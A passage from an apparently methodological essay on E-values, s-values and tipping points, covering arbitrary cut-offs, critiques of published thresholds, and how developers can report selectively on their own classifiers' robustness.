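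Rafe and Das defend their reading by saying that 1.16 exceeds most of the associations they observed for measured covariates. Gender is an exception, since women scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than men on both enthusiasm for AI and the rating of AI driving. A common rough conversion turns each difference into a risk ratio of about 1.25, so a hidden variable with associations as strong as gender's might well remove the effect. For comparison, *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* reports a confidence-limit E-value of about 1.16 and calls the robustness "only modest".

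### Cut-offs and conventions

A fixed cut-off for E-values can be badly wrong, although it would stop authors from choosing their own adjectives to describe them. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that E-values above 1.25 are generally considered to indicate causal effects. An E-value of 1.25 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.04, so almost any association would count as causal under this rule. The study also gives 9 as the E-value for smoking and lung cancer. That looks like the risk ratio, since a ninefold risk has an E-value of about 17.5.

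For this reason among others, VanderWeele and Mathur propose no cut-offs and instead suggest that authors list the measured covariates most strongly associated with the outcome. *Associations of cannabis use, tobacco use, and incident anxiety*, a review of psychiatric studies, also rejects cut-offs. The review first had experts agree on which confounders a study must adjust for, then checked each study against that list.

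Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value measures how little a distribution has to shift to overturn a finding. They write that a threshold should depend on the shift expected between settings, but for practitioners who want a concrete number, they recommend treating values above 0.6 as a signal of instability, based on their experience. Judging by that number means relying on a convention that suits some claims better than others.

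For the average of a normally distributed variable, the s-value falls below 0.6 only if the average is more than one standard deviation from zero. Many useful treatments have smaller effects than that. For an error rate with a limit of 10%, the s-value falls below 0.6 only if the test error is under about 0.023%, or one error in 4,300 cases. The classifier in the running example, which has a 5% test error, would pass only if the user could accept an error rate of 38%. The rule flags nearly every useful classifier, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

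A convention can still be useful if it comes from data about the relevant kind of shift. A hospital group could require that a model tolerate the largest change in error rate seen at nine out of ten of its earlier sites. People can check where this cut-off came from and revise it as more sites report.

### Developers who report on their own models

Every choice left to the author lets a developer make its own model look better. The developer can quote $\gamma$ when its model has very few errors, as with the robot, and pick a generous limit or weak benchmarks. It can also decide whether to publish a tipping point at all. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that medical researchers already report E-values selectively. The E-values for confidence limits in Blum and colleagues' sample were somewhat larger than those in a study that calculated E-values whether or not the original papers had reported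 them. This fits selective reporting, although the two sets of papers may also have differed in other ways.

A less obvious way to raise the tipping point is to change the test set. Suppose the developer tests the same classifier on photographs with 5% night scenes instead of 10%. The test error falls from 5% to 3.6%, and the observed tipping point for the 10% limit rises from 2 to about 2.8. The classifier is no better, and the customer with 30% night scenes still gets an error rate of 10.6%. Night scenes are now six times as common in that customer's data as in the test set, up from three times, so the customer's shift has grown along with the tolerance. Tipping points from different test sets can therefore be compared only if the reports describe what each test set contained.

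In clinical trials, a second analyst partly solves the incentive problem. The FDA ran its own analysis of CodeBreaK 200, so it did not have to rely on the sponsor's. Customers who buy a classifier usually have no access to the test results, and few have the staff to analyse them. An outside evaluator could analyse the results for many customers at once. For a plain error rate, the evaluator would need only the error counts for each recorded feature, such as time of day, which a developer can publish without releasing the photographs.

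Oodally and colleagues recommend fixing the rules for choosing a sensitivity parameter's range before seeing the results. A developer could likewise commit in advance to its limit, scale, confidence level and benchmarks. Better still, customers could set the limit, since they know how much an error would harm them. VanderWeele and Mathur expect selective reporting to continue until journals require some form of sensitivity analysis. Customers who ask every developer for the same report would similarly make it harder to publish a tipping point only when it is large.
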